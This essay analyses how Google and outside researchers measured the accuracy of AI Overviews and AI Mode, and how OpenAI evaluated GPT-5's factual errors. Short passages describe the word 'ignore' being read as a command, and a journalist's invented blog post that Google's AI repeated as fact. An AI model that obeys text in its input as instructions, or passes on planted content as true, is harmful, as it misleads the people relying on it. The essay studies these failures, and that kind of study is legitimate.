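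Raters are good at telling whether a new version is better than an old one. Side-by-side comparisons are less useful for measuring how often either version is wrong, because raters say which page they prefer. If both pages give the same wrong date, for example, the error won't affect the choice.

Venkatachary reports that when Google let its models write more fluent, human-sounding replies, the replies contained more inaccuracies, and human evaluators trusted them more and caught fewer of the errors. Google therefore limited how conversational SGE could be. That was sensible, but it also means Google knew its evaluators became less reliable as the writing became more fluent, so a low error count could partly reflect fluent writing rather than accuracy.

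### Typical queries and live traffic

For SGE, Google analysed results on "broad, representative query sets" and studied more closely the topics where it expected problems. A representative set works well for estimating how often ordinary users get a bad answer, as long as the graders are competent, but it is likely to miss rare failures. Google (2008) explained the difficulty when it wrote that every day it receives many millions of queries that it has never seen before and will never see again.

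Live-traffic experiments partly get around this by using the queries people type that day. Google usually starts by switching a feature on for 0.1 percent of people and compares them with a control group who don't have it. It ran 16,871 such experiments in 2023. It looks at what people click, how many searches they make, how long they take to click, and whether they give up.

None of these measures shows whether an answer is true. Someone who reads the false claim that bikes travel free to Northvale with a helmet, believes it and closes the browser looks the same in the data as someone who got the right answer. A false answer stated confidently might even score better than a correct "it depends", because the user has no reason to search again.

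In March 2024, Google began a live trial of AI answers on a small percentage of US searches, showing them for the first time to people who hadn't signed up. Google told the trade journalist Barry Schwartz that it wanted to learn what a more general population would think of them (*Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface*). It restricted the trial to queries for which it had high confidence in the answers, such as how to get marks off painted walls. This was a reasonable way to protect users, but it kept riskier queries out of the trial. If the May launch covered a wider range of queries, the trial provided little evidence about the added ones.

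Google says its red team, whose job is to think of strange queries, used new approaches for problems specific to generative AI. It doesn't say what those approaches were or what the team found.

### Rocks and glue

According to Google, practically no one had searched "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. Hardly any web pages seriously consider the question, which makes it a data void. Seven months before the launch, Venkatachary had named data voids as a case in which SGE aimed to show no AI answer. The safeguard existed but didn't stop this query, so the first failure was in triggering.

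The search engine then found one of the few pages that addressed the question. It was a 2021 article from the satirical newspaper The Onion that a geological software company had republished on its website. An article about rocks probably looks more trustworthy there than on The Onion.

Finally, the model used the page it had to write an answer claiming that geologists recommend eating "at least one small rock a day". The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* traced this claim almost word for word to the Onion headline. The answer linked to a page that supported it, so a check for unsupported claims, such as Microsoft's groundedness score, would have passed it. Google is right that the model didn't make anything up, but following the answer could still hurt someone.

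The glue answer is harder for Google to explain away, because the query was an ordinary one about cheese not sticking to pizza. The web presumably has plenty of sound advice on this, so there was no data void and no obvious reason to withhold an answer. But the search engine also retrieved a Reddit thread in which a user had joked 11 years earlier that adding glue to the sauce would give it "a little unique flavor", according to The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*.

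Google points out that forums are often a good source of first-hand advice. This comment was on topic and written as a tip, and the model treated it as one. The answer quoted in 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* begins "You can also add", so the suggestion to add glue seems to have come after more conventional ones.

Any rater who saw either answer would surely have objected, but raters were very unlikely to see them. Suppose that one AI answer in 20,000 repeats a joke as fact. A random test of 1,000 answers would have a 95 percent chance of including no such answer. If the feature writes 100 million answers a day, about 5,000 of them would present jokes as fact, and a few would be funny enough to go viral. A test set might well include a question about pizza, but probably not the one for which the search engine retrieves this particular thread.

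A red team could have done better, because it can deliberately look for satire. After the first examples came out, the writer Parker Molloy ran further tests and found that AI Overviews couldn't distinguish satire from news. Another user asked what colour highlighters the CIA uses and got "black", from a 2005 Onion joke. The failures were therefore easy to find for anyone who thought to test satire. Google's red team may not have thought to test it, or may have found the failures and considered them too rare to matter.

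### Fakes and trick questions

Google said in its defence that a "very large number" of the screenshots were fakes. These included dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, which Google said had never appeared. It encouraged people to run the searches themselves.

Repeating a search can confirm that a screenshot of an AI Overview is real, but it can't show that one is fake. If the answer doesn't appear, the screenshot could be fake, the model could have written something different this time, or Google could have already removed the answer, as it was doing at the time. Only Google has the logs needed to tell which. Still, the fakes are a good reason not to estimate an error rate from social media, where people share the funniest answers, whether or not they are real.

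Google also said that people were typing nonsensical new searches, "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that such searches show what ordinary users see. But it does less to excuse the failures, because the glue query was ordinary and Google's own red team was supposed to write nonsensical searches like these.

Google has kept using this argument. Search Engine Land reported that Google said an accuracy test by The New York Times had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people search for. In July 2026 Google responded similarly when Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, called its AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children. *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the queries "ambiguous and contrived". Both objections may be correct. But only Google can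 draw a random sample of real Google searches, and it could settle the matter by having people check the AI answers to those searches and publishing the results.

### Two published results

Google has come closest to publishing its test results in a May 2024 post. It wrote that its tests showed the accuracy rate of AI Overviews was "on par" with that of featured snippets, an older feature that displays a passage from a web page above the search results.

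Google didn't give the accuracy rate of either feature, so the two could be on par at 99 percent or at 80 percent. Google also didn't say how many answers it checked, who checked them, or what counted as accurate.

Even if AI Overviews and featured snippets had the same error rate, their risks might differ. A featured snippet quotes a single page, so a reader has some chance of noticing that it comes from a joke. An AI Overview combines several pages into one fluent paragraph, and Google itself found that people trust fluent text more and catch fewer errors in it. If overviews also appear on more queries than snippets do, the same error rate produces more errors in total.

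Google's other result was that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. A violation here means an answer that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". Most factual errors are none of these, so the figure is not a factual error rate. If 7 million queries produced 70,000 overviews with a wrong date or price, one answer in a hundred would be false, but the number of violations could still be zero.

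Google counted unique queries, so a harmful answer to a question that a million people typed would count once, the same as one that a single person saw. It also counted only the violations it had found, and it doesn't say whether it screened every answer or relied mostly on feedback and outside reports, which it mentions in the same paragraph. If it relied on reports, the true rate could be much higher. Confirming a rate this low from a random sample would take around 21 million answers with no violations.

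### Withholding answers

Google made more than a dozen technical changes in the two weeks or so after the launch. Some limited the model's use of satire, and of forum posts that might lead to bad advice. Others changed which queries produced an overview. Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't get one, added restrictions for queries where overviews weren't proving helpful, and tightened the rules for health queries. It already aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

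Limiting when AI Overviews appear lowers the risk without making the model better at recognising satire. Without an overview, the user sees a list of links. The Onion's article may still be among them, but the user has to open it, see what sort of page it is and decide whether to believe it, as search users had done for 25 years. Google can also make this change in days, while training a model to understand satire might take months.

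How much filtering helps depends on which queries the system can recognise as risky. In a hypothetical million AI answers, 10,000 are replies to nonsensical queries and 30 percent of those are wrong, as are 1 percent of the other 990,000. That makes 3,000 absurd errors and 9,900 ordinary ones, such as an outdated price. If a filter blocks four out of five of the nonsensical queries, the absurd errors fall to 600 and people mostly stop sharing screenshots of them. But the overall error rate only falls from about 1.3 percent to 1.1 percent, because the ordinary errors are in answers to queries that look safe.

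Google's repairs may not have completely fixed the glue answer. On June 12, almost two weeks after Google described them, Fortune (2024) ran a story with the subheading "‘Glue in pizza’ remains strong".

### Answering more queries again

A company can also loosen its limits on when a feature appears after release, as Google has done. In March 2025 Google moved AI Overviews to a newer model, Gemini 2.0, began showing them more often for some types of query and opened them to teenagers and people without an account, according to Popular Science's *Google is expanding AI search, whether you like it or not*. That month, Google's public description of the feature still said that overviews might not appear for current events or breaking stories. The May version, *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), no longer has that sentence. Google may have removed the sentence, which had described a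 real safeguard, only to tidy the text.

Google doesn't publish its criteria for showing an AI Overview, so outsiders have to infer them from results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and recorded which ones got an overview.

| Trending queries | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| All | 13.7% |
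| Phrased as questions | 64.7% |
| Not phrased as questions | 9.5% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 46.1% |
| Science | 39.9% |
| Health | 26.6% |
| Law and government | 9.6% |
| Politics | 7.5% |

The low rate for politics fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics. The rate for health, about twice the average, fits less well, although it is based on only 278 queries. Major events didn't suppress overviews either. On April 2, the day of the Artemis II moon launch, 32.1 percent of the queries got one. Trending queries aren't typical searches, and roughly half of these were about sports, so the overall rate of 13.7 percent may not hold for Search as a whole.

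Xu and colleagues also compared how often each topic triggered an overview with how well the cited pages supported the overviews' claims. They found no significant correlation and warn that topics with few overviews aren't necessarily safer. With only 19 topics, the test could have missed a moderate relationship, but there's no sign that Google shows overviews mainly where they are best supported.

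In an April 2026 interview summarised by PPC Land, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, partly explained how Google decides when to show an overview. Searching for "Corgi" brings up links, while "What is a Corgi?" brings up an overview, but Reid said the question mark doesn't decide this. Google learns "over time based on user signals" where an overview adds value, and it can cover more cases as its models improve. User signals can show that people who type "Corgi" want pictures, but they are a worse guide to accuracy, for the same reason that live-traffic experiments are. In NIST's pilot, too, users of the travel and meal-planning chatbots saw less risk than the experts did.

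Expanding AI Overviews to more kinds of queries can cause failures that earlier tests could not have included. In 2026 Google began offering definitions of many more words in many more languages. People soon noticed that searching for the word "ignore" disrupted AI Overviews. Reid said in a June interview, also covered by PPC Land, that the system "thought it was a command instead of a definition". Google fixed the bug, which did little harm. Reid added that medical and financial queries get extra scrutiny before a launch.

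Schwartz (2026) showed in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that by October 2026 overviews were appearing for random typing and for queries that matched no web page. In one example, the overview suggested that the message might be a typo, which is harmless and probably correct. Schwartz doubted that this behaviour was new. However, Google's remedy for nonsensical queries in 2024 was to show no overview, and now it sometimes relies on the model to recognise them.

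### AI Mode

Google released the more conversational AI Mode in similar stages, but over about two months rather than the year it took for AI Overviews. Trusted testers and paying volunteers tried it in March 2025. Google then showed the AI Mode tab to a small percentage of people in the United States who hadn't joined Labs, as it announced in *New ways to interact with information in AI Mode*. In May it began opening AI Mode to everyone in the country, with newer features still going to Labs users first, according to Google's *AI in Search*. A year later, AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users.

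A shorter trial can still be good if enough people take part, and Google says millions did. But AI Mode is harder to test than AI Overviews. Its users' queries were about twice as long as ordinary searches, and longer queries vary more, so a test set of the same size covers less of what people ask. Users can also ask follow-up questions, and Google warns that the system may lose track of the earlier conversation or carry it over after the user has changed the subject. A rater who compares two results pages for a single query won't see either problem. Microsoft had learned in 2023 that long conversations could go wrong in ways that short ones didn't.

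AI Mode also relies less on withholding answers. It shows only links when the system isn't confident enough in its answer, but Google says it answers "far more queries" than AI Overviews do because its models are more advanced. Google has also tried to improve the models by training them to make statements that are likely to be accurate and backed by the retrieved material. Unlike limiting which queries get an AI answer, this training could reduce mundane errors as well as absurd ones. Google gives no figures for how much it has reduced either kind.

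### What Google discloses now

In January 2026 the CNN journalist Clare Duffy asked Robby Stein, a Google executive who works on AI search, how the company catches mistakes. The transcript appears in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026). Stein said that Google runs "numerous types of questions through the system" and checks them all. Staff look for the pattern behind each mistake, which Google calls a loss. For instance, an answer may link to the wrong brand's website because the page mentions both brands. Fixing the pattern should fix many similar answers. Stein said the team also looks "religiously" at the thumbs-down reports that users send.

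This is a believable account of how to improve a product, and finding the cause of an error is more useful than deleting one bad answer. However, it doesn't estimate how many errors remain. Stein said that the "vast majority" of people get very good responses, but he didn't say how many questions Google checks, how it picks them or what share of the answers fail. Thumbs-down reports also miss any errors that users don't notice.

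Google keeps changing the models it uses in Search. On November 12, 2026, it announced that it was bringing Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search worldwide (Stein, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). That month it also extended Gemini 4 Carbon from its top tier of AI Mode subscribers to the next tier down. Subscribers got Gemini 4 Neon on December 3 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*). Offering a model to paying subscribers first is a kind of staged release.

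Any of these changes could have raised or lowered the error rate. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google has also removed the model's name from the top of the AI Mode page. Outsiders who test AI Mode today may therefore have trouble telling which model they tested.

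## Outside measurements of AI Overviews

The computer scientist David Bader points out in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that Google hasn't published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data, so outsiders run searches and grade the answers themselves.

Two large tests of AI Overviews from 2026 used very different methods. The AI company Oumi asked Google questions with known answers and checked whether the overviews got them right. Xu and colleagues reused the trending searches from their study of when overviews appear, and checked whether the pages cited in each overview supported what it said.

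### Oumi's test for The New York Times

Oumi ran its test at the request of The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. Malaysia's The Star reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

Oumi's software typed 4,326 questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA into Google. It expanded each overview, took a screenshot and converted it to text, then fetched the passages the overview linked to. If Google showed no overview, the software waited a minute and retried, up to several times. GPT-5 graded each overview against the benchmark's answer, and Oumi's own AI model, HallOumi++, checked every claim in the overview against the linked passages. Oumi ran this test in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

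| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that the links did not fully back | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully backed | about 54% | 39% |

Oumi published the 39 percent figure, and the 54 percent can be calculated from the two figures above it. Google's answers became more accurate, but the linked pages became less likely to confirm everything in an answer.

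GPT-5 counted an overview as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it also made false claims. Search Engine Land reported that Google gave the right age at death but the wrong date of death for the baseball player Dick Drago. If the question was about his age, that overview counts as correct. The share of overviews without any false claim must therefore be lower than 91 percent, but Oumi didn't measure it.

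Some of the wrong answers came from misreading a good source. Google linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, but wrote that there was no record of his induction. Asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism page but named the Neuse instead of the Little River. Another wrong answer relied on poor sources. Google wrote that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, though the correct year is 1986, and linked to a Facebook post without the date, an inexact travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

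The figures on support are less reliable than those on accuracy. A link in an overview often leads to one highlighted passage on a page. Oumi kept only overviews whose links all worked this way, and it checked claims against those passages, not the full pages. If a page confirmed a claim outside the highlighted passage, HallOumi++ would probably have marked it as unsupported. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have used text outside the passages, or sources that Google doesn't show.

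The rise from 37 to 56 percent has several possible explanations. Gemini 3 may add more claims that nothing supports, or it may draw on more of each page than the link highlights. It may also write longer overviews, which would fail more often because a single unsupported claim is enough to fail an overview.

Oumi also doesn't say how many overviews it graded. The 4,326 figure is the number of searches before Oumi dropped those with unusable links. The Times mentions 5,380 cited sources, about 1.2 per search, so either Oumi counted each source only once, even if several overviews cited it, or it dropped many overviews.

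### Where the questions came from

OpenAI built SimpleQA to test what a model knows without looking anything up. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's "AI trainers", whom it employs to write and check such material, wrote the questions. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would never change and a web page to prove it. For example, the answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is Michio Sugeno.

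The trainer then looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If all four were right, the trainer had to write a different question. A second trainer independently answered each remaining question, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two trainers agreed and their sources came from at least two websites.

This procedure selects questions that models get wrong. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, answered 38 percent correctly. The questions are also obscure, and 119 ask when Colombian municipalities were founded.

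The benchmark's questions are easier for a search engine. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI meant the benchmark for models without internet access. Every question has an answer on at least two websites, and for about four in five, one of those sites is Wikipedia. The Times reports that in Google's testing, Gemini 3 on its own was wrong 28 percent of the time, three times as often as the overviews in Oumi's test.

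SimpleQA also leaves out some problems that are hard for search engines. It has no data voids, because the trainers had to find sources, and no facts that go out of date. The Times article opens with a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He read that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a headline about it. SimpleQA couldn't have caught that error because its questions had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

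### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson objected that the searches were unrealistic, and told the New York Post (2026) that the test "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" and that the benchmark was "known for being full of errors".

OpenAI estimated the errors by having a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. After excluding mistakes by the trainer and the grader, Wei and colleagues found real problems with 2.8 percent of the questions. For example, reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. If that estimate is right, errors in the answer key account for at most three of the nine points that the overviews lost in February.

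In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the SimpleQA benchmark down to 1,000 questions and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without search after each step. The score combines the share of all questions that the model answered correctly with the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
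| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct disputed answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all get right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

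At the sixth step, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12 percent) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That share is probably too high for the full set, because at earlier steps they had favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and models can appear wrong when the answer key is faulty. The true share is probably between 3 and 12 percent. Near the top of that range, errors in the answer key could explain most of the overviews' apparent errors.

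Oumi replied that the choice hardly matters because Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by about 3 points. However, the table shows that fixing the answers raised Gemini's score by more than four points, and the researchers then removed easy questions until the score was back where it had started. Similar scores therefore show that the two versions are about equally hard, but they don't show that the original answer key is accurate.

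Haas and colleagues also write that models with search answer nearly every question in the cleaned-up version correctly. By comparison, 91 percent looks less impressive, unless the faulty answers account for the gap.

The improvement from 85 to 91 percent is more reliable, because Oumi used the same answer key both times. But the questions and answers have been public since 2024, so a newer model could have learned some of them in training.

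The complaint about AI grading is weak when applied to accuracy, because GPT-5 had the right answer and only had to decide whether the overview matched it. When Wei and colleagues read 300 responses that an OpenAI model had graded in this way, they disagreed with two of the grades. Google's researchers also use an OpenAI model to grade SimpleQA Verified, but they found that the original grading instructions could be too strict about numbers. Under those instructions, the grader marked an answer of 8,333 UN volunteers wrong because the answer key had 8,282.

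Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is harder, and Google's criticism is reasonable here. Oumi reports that it checked 25 accurate overviews by hand and found that HallOumi++ made no false positive judgments and about 3 percent false negatives. That is a small sample to support a headline figure. Nobody else can repeat the check because Oumi hasn't released HallOumi++. Oumi also sells tools for building similar models.

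Google is right that most people's searches are unlike SimpleQA's questions, such as one asking for the founding date of Motavita, Boyacá. That doesn't mean AI Overviews are more accurate on ordinary searches, which include breaking news, vague questions and requests for advice, all of which SimpleQA excludes. Oumi's 9 percent error rate applies to questions about obscure, settled facts that the web can answer, and there's no good way to convert it into an error rate for Google Search.

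Unlike Google, The Decoder objects that Oumi never tested whether people would have done better with the ordinary list of links. Websites also contain errors, and a person in a hurry might have misread the page about Goldsboro just as Gemini did.

### Checking claims against the cited pages

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of artificial questions by using trending searches, 7,583 of which produced an overview. Each search came from a fresh browser in Virginia with no history, which limited the effect of personalisation. The software saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited, typically eight.

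Trending searches have no set of verified answers to check against, so Xu and colleagues tested whether the cited pages supported each overview. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split each overview into single factual claims that make sense on their own. An overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, for instance, became 13 claims, including "The 2026 NFL Draft will be broadcast on ABC."

In that example, the overview listed ESPN first among the broadcasters, but the model left the claim about ESPN out of the 13 it extracted. Two graduate students checked 100 overviews by hand and found that only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but that the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six.

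The instructions also told the model to skip advice, so the notorious tip about putting glue on pizza probably would not have counted as a claim.

Grok then compared each claim with the full text of all the cited pages and gave it one of five labels. The examples below are from the study.

| Label | Claim in the overview | What the cited pages say | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | The same | 84.6% |
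| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | Last year's end time and the usual length | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is from 2024 | One page has 2023, another 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | It loops around without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Nothing about AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as failures, and by that count 11.0 percent of claims failed. Only 42 percent of overviews had no failures. In 2.7 percent of overviews, unsupported claims outnumbered supported ones, and 64 overviews had no supported claims.

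As with the Northvale train, whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Coachella may well sell tickets on AXS even if the cited source doesn't support that claim, and the 11 percent leaves out false claims that Google copied accurately from its sources.

The measurement tests Google's statement that overviews "generally don't hallucinate" in the way other products might. Even if many of the omissions are harmless, thousands of claims with no visible source are hard to reconcile with a system that writes only what its sources support.

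### How solid the 11 percent is

Xu and colleagues couldn't collect pages from Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, which made up about 14 percent of the citations. If a claim's only source was a Reddit thread, Grok would have labelled it "Omitted" however well the thread supported it. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that every omitted or incorrect claim in an overview citing such a site was supported. The failure rate then fell from 11.0 to 5.3 percent. That assumption is far too generous, so the true effect is surely smaller.

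Pages that change quickly caused a similar problem. Only 48 percent of claims in the climate category were supported, mostly because people were looking up the weather. The software often fetched the forecast hours or days after Google wrote the overview, and by then the temperature had changed. School closings had the same effect on the education category.

Both problems make overviews look worse than they are, but the combined rate for omissions and contradictions, 9.6 percent, may still not be the conservative ceiling that Xu and colleagues call it. Two people relabelled 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and disagreed with two, both of which were too favourable. One of these was a "Clear", a label that covers about 83,000 claims, so even a small share of overly favourable verdicts there could add several percentage points to the rate.

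Roughly between one in 20 and one in seven of the claims Xu and colleagues checked lacked support in the cited pages. About half of their queries concerned sports. Oumi's equivalent figure is one in three. Oumi's harder questions may explain part of that gap, but Oumi also checked only the linked passages, while Xu and colleagues checked whole pages.

Xu and colleagues also rated the cited websites, using a credibility score that combines ratings by experts and ordinary people. Cited sites averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for first-page results from the same search. There was no significant difference on a measure based on links between sites. Nearly 30 percent of the cited domains didn't appear on the first page, so Google seems to use different criteria to choose sources for overviews than to rank links.

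Overviews that cited better sites weren't noticeably more faithful to them. This makes sense because choosing a page and summarising it are separate steps, and Gemini can misread the Hall of Fame's own website as easily as a blog. Google can reduce the number of jokes and rumours in its answers by picking better sources, but this probably won't stop the model from adding claims that the sources don't make.

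The study also compared overviews for the many queries that trended for several days. When the same query produced an overview on two of those days, the text was identical only 0.06 percent of the time. A correct answer saved on one day is therefore weak evidence of what people will read the next day.

### Health

In the study by Xu and colleagues, health answers had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8 percent. Yet The Guardian reported, in an investigation that Oumi links to, that AI Overviews put people at risk with misleading health advice. In an article cited in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), The Guardian reported on January 11, 2026, that Google had removed some of its health summaries.

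These findings are compatible. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, too few to catch a rare but dangerous answer, and they checked whether sources supported the overviews, not whether the advice was medically sound. A summary can match its source and still leave out a condition that makes the advice unsafe for a particular patient. Journalists look for bad answers, as red teams do, so their examples don't show how common such answers are.

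Removing a summary suggests that Google found it hard to defend. The removal protects the next person who types the same query, but may not protect someone who words the question differently.

For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care and compared AI Overviews with featured snippets. The two were inconsistent with each other on 33 percent of the results pages where both appeared.

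This complicates Google's claim that overviews are about as accurate as snippets. If every inconsistency meant that at least one of the two was wrong, their error rates would add up to at least 33 percent, and equal accuracy would put each at 16.5 percent or more. The real rates may well be lower, because two answers can differ without either being false. Still, a parent who sees conflicting answers about a baby on one page has a problem whichever is right. Hu and colleagues found medical safeguards in only 11 percent of the overviews and 7 percent of the snippets.

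### Child accounts

Common Sense Media gave the harshest verdict, "unacceptable risk," in *Google Search* (2026). Testers set up accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, turned on Google's filter for explicit content, and ran more than 2,600 interactions with AI Overviews and AI Mode between May 19 and July 1. Parents cannot turn off either feature separately from Search.

| Test | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
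|---|---|---|
| Known facts, such as current officeholders: accurate | 85–90% | 90–100% |
| News from the previous few days: fully accurate | about 75% | about 75% |
| Questions with a false premise: premise rejected | about 50% | about 80% |
| Signs of a crisis: hotline or medical referral given | 58% | 77% |

The figure for known facts is close to Oumi's, which makes both slightly more credible. The questions with false premises are more informative. Testers asked about a Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy "last Thursday". There had been no such ruling, but AI Overviews described a unanimous decision and named the defendant. When asked how an investigation into TikTok had ended, it reported a $400 million settlement, although the case was still open. It also made up a rating by Common Sense Media.

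Every question in SimpleQA has a true premise, so Oumi's test couldn't detect this weakness. People misremember the news, and children probably do so more than most. The percentages are rough, however, because the tests on recent events used 280 prompts in total, split between two features, two accounts and several kinds of question.

For the crisis tests, Common Sense Media chose 214 prompts per feature that it thought called for a hotline or a doctor. Many of the failures weren't factual errors. When a tester posing as a child with an eating disorder wrote about feeling better after vomiting, AI Overviews replied that this was "completely normal" and explained the biology. Much of that answer may be accurate and might have passed a claim-by-claim check, but it's a terrible one to give that child. Other failures were misinformation. Both features sometimes gave the number of an eating-disorder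 helpline that had closed in 2023.

Google's objection that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived" is partly right, because some of them are ambiguous. For example, a tester searched for information about extreme weight loss, then asked about a red mark on the knuckles. AI Overviews suggested eczema, a reasonable answer to the question on its own. AI Mode took the earlier searches into account, identified the mark as a sign of repeated vomiting and urged emergency care. Google evidently has technology that can resolve at least some of the ambiguity.

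Common Sense Media wrote the queries itself, though it tried to imitate how children ask things, so 58 percent isn't a reliable estimate of how often real children in crisis get help. The failures still matter, because an unneeded hotline number does little harm, while a missing one could lead to a death. Common Sense Media set its pass mark at 95 percent for this reason. AI Mode reached 96 percent on the prompts about suicide, so the standard can be met.

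Google saw a draft and said it had made changes to address some of the prompts. Common Sense Media didn't check those changes before publishing, so the answers to these prompts may have improved since.

The testers also repeated identical history questions, and 43 percent of the repeats produced answers that differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective. These differences matter more than the constant rewording that Xu and colleagues saw, because two pupils in the same class could look up the same homework question and get different accounts without knowing it.

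### Conspiracy theories

An overview can also mislead without getting any fact wrong. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, studied how Google handles two conspiracy theories. One claims that aircraft trails ("chemtrails") are part of a secret programme to alter the weather. The other claims that the "15-minute city", an urban planning model, is a plot by a global elite to monitor and control residents.

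For a week in January 2026, researchers ran neutral searches such as "15-minute cities" alongside ones that a believer in a conspiracy theory might type, such as "15 minute city segregation". The loaded searches produced notably different overviews. Most of these still rejected the theory, though they often just called it misinformation without explaining why. But 12.5 percent of the overviews about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

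That figure depends on judgment, and the example they give is mild. The overview says that critics focus on "the control aspect", "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Some readers would call this a fair description of what critics say, but others would notice that it never says the alleged plot doesn't exist. The overview would probably pass a test that checks each claim against its source.

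Google replied that overviews try to match web content to the words in the query, like traditional search, and that the "vast majority" are accurate. This matching can surface misinformation. If someone's query assumes a conspiracy, the search engine will look for pages that use the same words, and believers will have written many of them.

Google did better on chemtrails, a theory it had dealt with before. After researchers criticised it in 2015 for giving the theory visibility, it demoted the problematic results. The 2025 paper *Just Asking Questions* found a similar pattern in a test of six AI systems, including Google's, on nine conspiracy theories. It reported that companies seemed to pay particular attention to theories about national traumas such as 9/11 and to avoiding any appearance of racism, but that protection was inconsistent elsewhere. A test that uses only famous conspiracy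 theories will therefore make a product look safer than it is.

Newer topics are easier to exploit because fewer reliable pages compete with the false ones. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, showed this by publishing a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota championship he had invented. A day later, Google's answer also ranked him first and cited his victory. A Google spokesperson told the Times that most examples of this kind are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That's true of this example, but someone selling a product would target a search that customers do make.

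## OpenAI's factual-error test on real ChatGPT prompts

Unlike the outsiders who test AI Overviews, OpenAI knows what people type into its chatbot, ChatGPT. It used this knowledge to test GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, and reported the results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a document a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's risks and how the company tested for them.

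GPT-5 consists of several models. A fast one, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, while gpt-5-thinking reasons at length before it replies. Software called a router chooses between them. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3, the models they replaced.

### From prompts to error rates

OpenAI took prompts that it calls representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had each model answer them with web browsing on, as it normally is in ChatGPT. Another language model, the grader, extracted the factual claims from each answer, looked for evidence on the web, and marked errors as major or minor.

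This grader checks whether a claim is true, not whether a cited page supports it, so it could catch the false helmet rule on the Northvale train. But the grader searches the same web as the model, so if the only page on a subject is a joke, both may get the facts wrong.

OpenAI published these results:

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
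| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column matters because a model can make fewer errors by saying less. gpt-5-main did this to some extent, making 13 percent fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o. gpt-5-thinking made only about 6 percent fewer than o3, so brevity explains little of its improvement.

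The table also implies that o3 made about 1.1 wrong claims per answer, and gpt-5-thinking about 0.3. Yet only 22 percent of o3's answers contained a major error, so most of its errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few bad answers. The share of answers with a major error therefore depends heavily on what counts as major, which OpenAI doesn't define. OpenAI also doesn't say how many prompts it used or how it chose them.

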